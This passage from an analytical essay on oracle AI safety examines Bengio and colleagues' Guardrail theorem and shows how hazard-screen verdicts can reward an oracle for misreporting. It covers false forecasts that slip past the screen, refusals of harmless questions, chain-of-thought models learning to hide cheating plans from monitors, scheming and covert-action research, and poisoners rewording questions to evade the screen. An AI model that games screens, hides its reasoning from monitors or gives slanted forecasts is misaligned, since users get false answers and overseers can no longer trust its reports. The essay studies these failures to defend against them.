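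Nobody can calculate either number directly yet. Researchers could train many networks and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none wouldn't prove the claim, because it can miss rare ones. A stricter A_safe doesn't make the problem easier, because more Predictors then count as dangerous and R_shell may rise.

The theorem also depends on the rule for single releases working well over a whole deployment. Suppose the ideal posterior would release thousands of answers that each pass but together exceed A_safe. Predictors very close to it would do much the same, so nearly all the Predictors in the most accurate bands would be dangerous and R_shell would be close to 1. More training would increase the danger by bringing the Predictor closer to this ideal. Bengio and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the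 ideal posterior behind the Guardrail stays within A_safe. With that assumption, a Predictor that reaches the ideal is safe by definition, without relying on C_bad. The theorem is needed for the imperfect Predictors that training produces short of the ideal, one of which the developers will eventually deploy.

### What the theorem leaves out

The safety argument excludes deliberate misuse, such as running an honest Predictor without the Guardrail or with an H that ignores the intended harm. It also excludes queries written to deceive the system and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The Guardrail is meant to handle the poisoner who asks the toxin question through the ordinary service, and the theorem assumes that an ideal Predictor behind the Guardrail would handle such people well enough.

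Honest mistakes are also excluded if they come from a lack of data or computing power and don't fit together into a plan. The formal definition is broader, since it counts any Predictor as dangerous if deploying it raises the risk too far, whatever the reason. So when honest mistakes are common, the inequality still holds, but the argument that R_shell is small fails. A Predictor that overlooks the effect of its answers could release every recipe that works, even though it has no aim.

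The ideal posterior itself can also miss a hazard if the training data contain too little about it. If the data contain no evidence that a compound is poisonous, a perfectly trained Predictor will rate releasing the compound's recipe as harmless, and the Guardrail will release it. This release will not be an error by the theorem's measure.

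## How a hazard screen can give the oracle a stake again

Designers may use a hazard screen's verdicts for more than blocking dangerous answers. They might let the verdicts determine which answers earn a score, train the oracle on them, use them to rank candidate answers, or store them in the next dataset. Each use gives an answer's predicted effects another way to influence what the oracle or the surrounding system says.

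### Counting a blocked answer as an erasure

The counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers, and each erasure deprives a user of an answer. Nobody reads a blocked answer either, so a screen seems to provide extra training data without withholding any more answers from users. The designers may therefore be tempted to send blocked answers to the automatic grader, along with the randomly erased ones.

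Armstrong and O'Rourke's derivation requires that nobody reads a scored answer, and a blocked answer appears to meet that condition. But the derivation also treats the chance of a score as a constant. If ordinary erasures happen with probability ε and the screen blocks the answer o with probability b(o), the oracle now expects

[ε + (1 − ε) · b(o)] · E(S(F, o) | nobody reads o).

The first factor depends on the answer, so the oracle can gain by changing how often the grader scores it.

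Suppose ε is 1% and scores run from 0 to 1. An accurate answer that passes the screen might score 0.9, but the grader sees it in only 1% of episodes, so it earns 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 on average. A worse answer that scores 0.5 and that the screen always blocks earns the full 0.5. The oracle therefore does best by writing answers that look dangerous, and users get refusals to harmless questions.

With penalties, the incentive reverses. The quadratic score never rises above zero, so the oracle does better by avoiding the grader. An honest answer with an expected penalty of 0.1 incurs the full 0.1 if the screen blocks it. A false answer with a penalty of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 if it passes, because a passing answer has a 1% chance of being graded. If the oracle's estimate on the toxin question is 0.7 and the screen blocks every report above 0.5, the expected penalty is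 0.21 for the honest report and 0.0025 for a report of 0.5. The oracle would report 0.5, and the frightened chemist would read that the procedure is as likely to fail as to produce the toxin.

Blocking an answer also doesn't hide it completely, because the person who asked sees a refusal. Depositors might take a refusal to discuss their bank as a sign of trouble and rush to withdraw their money, so that the bank fails with probability 0.99. If the score is 1 − (F − o)², an oracle that reports 0.99 and gets blocked scores about 0.99, while the honest forecast of 0.3 passes the screen and scores 0.0079. The oracle is therefore rewarded again for a self-fulfilling forecast, even though nobody reads it.

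The designers can fix this by making the random draw before the oracle answers, independently of what it will say. If the draw produces an erasure, the answer goes to the grader without passing through the screen. Otherwise it goes to the screen, and the oracle gets no score whatever the verdict. The chance of a score is then ε for every answer, as in the original design, but the designers lose the extra training data.

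They still have to decide what to tell users. If users see the same notice for erasures and blocks, depositors may panic after an erasure too, and the oracle will correctly include that panic in its forecast. Telling users that an erasure was random avoids the panic, but they can then recognise every other refusal as a block.

Separating erasures from blocks also lets operators ask again after a block, because no score then depends on what follows. The rule against asking a second oracle applies only after an erasure.

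### Training on the screen's verdicts

Penalizing the oracle for each blocked answer rewards it for passing the screen, whether or not its answers are safe. Developers who see many blocked answers may add such a penalty, hoping the oracle will learn to give safer ones.

In the toxin example, let the developers score every answer and subtract a further λ whenever the screen blocks one. The honest report of 0.7 now costs 0.21 + λ, and a report of 0.5 costs 0.25, so any penalty above 0.04 makes the false report better. More generally, an oracle with an estimate p above 0.5 does best to report 0.5 whenever

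(p − 0.5)² < λ.

If λ is 0.09, the oracle reports every estimate between 0.5 and 0.8 as 0.5, while it reports higher estimates accurately and the screen blocks them. A chemist can't distinguish a true estimate of 0.5 from a 0.79 reported as 0.5. A poisoner who learns of the pattern will treat a reported 0.5 as promising.

The penalty would do more damage in Scientist AI, where one Predictor supplies both the answer and the forecast of harm. Training could reduce blocks by changing the answers or by lowering the harm forecasts. Lowering the forecasts produces the coordinated underestimates that make a Predictor dangerous, and the penalty would directly reward them. The safety theorem would then give little assurance, because it depends on training providing no such reward.

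Bengio and colleagues rule out the penalty because a Guardrail verdict is a predicted consequence of releasing an answer, and Requirement 3.36 bans training signals based on predicted consequences. They still require training on questions about harm. The Predictor may lose score because its forecast of harm is higher or lower than the ideal posterior's, but never because the forecast led to a block.

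Ordinary engineering can blur this distinction. Two saved versions may be equally accurate on the fixed dataset, but the Guardrail blocks 5% of one version's answers and 1% of the other's. Customers will prefer the second version, which may have learned something that makes its answers safer or may underestimate harm. An engineer who picks it for its low refusal rate rewards either trait, even if nothing in the training code refers to harm.

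Developers of language models already have some experience with this problem. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, the working that precedes an answer, and monitors search it for signs of misbehaviour. Experiments in 2025 found that penalising a model for visible plans to cheat can teach it to leave out the plans and continue cheating. A model is *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can predict important properties of its behaviour, such as deception. According to OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But that finding is about reinforcement learning in general, and a reward that depends on what the monitor finds could have a different effect.

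OpenAI came closer to testing such a reward by accident. During some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, the graders, which are language models whose scores feed into the reward, saw the chain of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. This is reassuring about accidental exposure in part of training, but it is weak evidence about the effects of deliberately penalizing everything a monitor detects.

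Even when misbehaviour becomes rarer, the reason may be unclear. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that rare, serious failures remained, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results. Similarly, if a screen blocks fewer answers over time, the oracle may have stopped giving dangerous ones or may have learned what the screen detects.

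Developers should therefore keep the screen's verdicts out of training and reserve some tests whose results never affect which version they release. The second rule is hard to follow because a test is useful mainly when somebody acts on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Evaluations during training can reveal a decline in monitorability early, but if developers restart training after every bad result, they will eventually keep a version partly because it passed.

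Outside auditors can check some of this. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo, will examine claims including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside the company for four months, with access to selected training data, saved versions and records of interventions in training. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters because an engineer may never have written down the reason for preferring one saved version. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level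 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

### Keeping the least hazardous of many answers

An oracle that writes explanations or research plans can answer the same question in many ways. The system might draw several answers and release the one with the lowest forecast of harm, without sending any signal back to the oracle. But the forecasts contain errors, and the answer with the lowest forecast is often one whose danger the screen has underestimated.

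Suppose all the answers are equally dangerous and the screen's errors are independent and normally distributed. The lowest of 10 forecasts will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value on average, and the lowest of 100 about 2.5. If each answer has a 10% chance of causing harm and the standard deviation is one unit of log-odds, the chosen answer's forecast will typically be 2.3% with 10 answers and 0.9% with 100.

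The table shows how often these answers get out under different procedures when the system treats a forecast below 1% as acceptable.

| Procedure | Chance of releasing an answer with a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| Draw one answer and release it if its forecast is below 1% | 0.8% |
| Draw 10, keep the lowest forecast, and release that answer if it is below 1% | 8% |
| Draw 100, keep the lowest forecast, and release that answer if it is below 1% | 56% |
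| Redraw until an answer passes | 100%, after about 120 draws on average |
| Draw any number and release the lowest forecast, with no threshold | 100% |

A veto on a single answer fails only if the forecast for that answer is badly wrong. Drawing more answers creates more chances for such an error, and redrawing until an answer passes amounts to searching for one. Ranking answers without a threshold always releases one of them, even if all are dangerous.

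When some answers really are safer, ranking tends to select them. If the real differences in log-odds are as large as the screen's errors, about half of the apparent reduction is real. Extra draws also do little damage when the screen makes the same error on every answer, such as failing to detect that a compound is poisonous, because a single veto would have failed too.

Ranking answers by hazard can also slant a numerical answer. Scientist AI's Explainer can propose several sets of considerations for the toxin question, each leading the Predictor to a slightly different probability, and the design averages these probabilities. If ten runs scatter around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average will be close to 0.7. A lower number would tempt fewer poisoners, so a Scaffold that instead released the least hazardous estimate would typically release about 0.62. The chemist would then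 receive a number chosen for its effect on poisoners, even though none of the ten estimates was itself slanted.

This selection affects the oracle if developers later train it to imitate the system's released answers. The oracle would then learn to produce the kinds of answers that ranked highly, including those that passed only because of errors in the screen.

The simplest protection is to settle on an answer before screening and let the screen only release or withhold it. Designers who want to choose among several answers can rank them by something unrelated to harm, such as how well they agree with known facts, and apply one veto to the top answer. They could also rank the answers by hazard and get a new forecast for the top one. This helps only to the extent that the new forecast avoids the first one's errors, and two forecasts from the same Predictor probably share many of them.

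Users can redraw answers themselves by rewording a question. If each wording gave the screen an independent 0.8% chance of error, a poisoner would need about 120 attempts to get past it. Bengio and colleagues make their Predictor stateless, so it keeps no memory of earlier questions. This makes it harder for the Predictor to carry out a plan over many answers, but the Scaffold then has to recognise repeated attempts and count them together.

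### Refusals in the next training set

After deployment, the system records which answers it released and refused and what happened next, and developers may add these records to a later training dataset. Even if every record is accurate, the screen has influenced which outcomes there are to record.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a certain class of procedures. 900 are chemists, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm after getting an answer, and the other 100 each have a 10% chance. If the screen answers only the chemists, the records will show 900 releases and about one harmful event. The screen will look unnecessary because it prevented the harm that would have shown the need for it. A successor that applies the recorded rate to everybody will forecast a 0.1% risk for the other 100 too, and about ten of them will do harm once it answers them.

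Developers can reduce this error by recording refusals alongside releases, with the forecast and the rule behind each decision. The successor can then learn that the 900 had already passed a screen. Bengio and colleagues' mathematical framework can represent such information with *selection variables*, which specify which statement became each observation in the dataset, so that the posterior can account for how people collected the data.

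But the framework treats these variables as causally exogenous, meaning nothing else in the causal model influences them. That assumption suits an archive collected before deployment. It is harder to defend for records of releases, because the previous Predictor's forecasts helped determine which releases happened.

A successor trained on thousands of refusals will also become good at predicting what the screen blocks. This ability gives it no reason to avoid a block as long as its training never rewards passing the screen. But if training had accidentally produced a hidden aim, the records of those refusals would help the successor evade the screen.

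A Predictor trained on a fixed dataset gets no reward for shaping its successor's data, but developers' choices over several generations can supply one. A company might try ten training recipes, keep the one that leads to the fewest refusals, and start the next generation from it. The lowest of ten refusal rates, like the lowest of ten harm forecasts, is probably due in part to underestimated harm. Even if no single run used consequence-dependent signals, the series of runs would. Bengio and colleagues' rule against selecting future Predictors by deployment outcomes forbids this. Developers can instead compare recipes on past events with known outcomes, where a harm forecast can be found too high or too low.

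The old Predictor may also help to prepare the new one's data. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio asked AI companies not to use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation, and similar caution makes sense for a system that only labels records. If the old Predictor rated an answer's risk at 2%, the new dataset should record the 2% as the old Predictor's forecast. Entering it as a fact about the answer would teach the new Predictor to repeat any mistake.

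### Can the whole system remain blind?

Even if designers close all these routes into the oracle's training, the screen still determines which answers people read. Bengio and colleagues call the guardrailed Predictor "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They argue in Remark 5.12 that this doesn't contradict the consequence invariance of the Predictor inside it, because the Guardrail belongs to the Scaffold and applies an explicit, external criterion. Under Requirement 5.19, the Scaffold's audited criteria can include the Predictor's forecasts of harm.

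One argument for their position is that the designers could reverse the Scaffold's aim without changing the Predictor. If the Scaffold released only the answers predicted to do harm, the trained Predictor would still give the toxin procedure the same chance of working, because its estimate doesn't depend on which outcome the Scaffold selects for. An aim written in code is also more practical than one hidden in a network's weights, since people can read it, argue about it and change it without retraining anything.

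A veto is also a weak tool for influencing the world. For each question, the Scaffold can only release or withhold one number, so it can't adjust the number to suit its readers. It can still influence them by choosing which numbers to withhold.

The objection is that readers deal with the whole system. The guarded system cares about consequences in LawZero's sense, because its forecasts of harm influence what it releases. Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system may be agentic even when its Predictor is not, and their argument does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor. Bengio explained to Wiblin how such an agent could work. It would query the Predictor for how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the outputs to choose what to do. A Guardrail does this on a small scale, choosing between releasing and abstaining, with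 the single goal of avoiding H.

The objection is strongest when the Scaffold chooses among fixed points, the forecasts that would each come true if published. In the bank example these are 0.3 and 0.99. Requirement 5.19 allows the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, so if H is the bank's failure, it publishes 0.3 and the bank probably survives. A speculator who had bet against the bank could instead define H as its survival, and the same code would publish 0.99, an equally accurate forecast that would ruin the bank. In both cases the Scaffold chooses by comparing outcomes, whereas a disinterested Predictor has no reason to prefer either forecast.

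The effect can build up over many forecasts. In the random walk, any probability from 0.25 to 0.75 is accurate once published. Consequence invariance prevents the Predictor from steering the marker towards a chosen side, but the Scaffold has no such restriction. Let H be the event that the marker ends at 0 or to its left after 100 steps. If the Scaffold publishes 0.5 every time, H has a 54% chance. If it always picks the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm, it publishes 0.75 every time, and the chance of H falls below one in a million, even though all 100 forecasts are accurate.

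Auditing the criterion may not reveal this power. The criterion could be one line of code that picks the candidate with the lowest forecast of H. An auditor can understand that line at once, but its effects depend on everything the Predictor has learned about how people respond to forecasts. To find those effects, the auditor would have to compare the Scaffold's choices over many questions with what it would have published under a criterion that ignored harm.

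The safety theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it applies to a system that releases either the Predictor's own number or nothing. A Scaffold that ranks many candidates follows a different policy, so someone would have to work out again how many Predictors are dangerous under it. Bengio and colleagues present Requirement 5.19 as sufficient for their analysis and leave the requirements for more capable Scaffolds to future work.

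Their claim about the Predictor therefore still holds despite the objection, but it doesn't make the whole system disinterested. If the system can only veto a single forecast, its interest in outcomes affects only whether it publishes. When it ranks fixed points by hazard, it also chooses which accurate forecast will come true. Designers can keep hazard out of that choice, for example by having the system select the fixed point closest to the forecast for a world without publication. For a bank that would fail with probability 0.3 if nothing were published, this rule also selects 0.3, regardless of who has bet on the outcome. In other cases it will select the more harmful forecast, and the Scaffold can then only release it or abstain. Publishing every fixed point would be more open, but a depositor who reads that the bank will almost certainly fail if people panic has a good reason to withdraw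 her money first.
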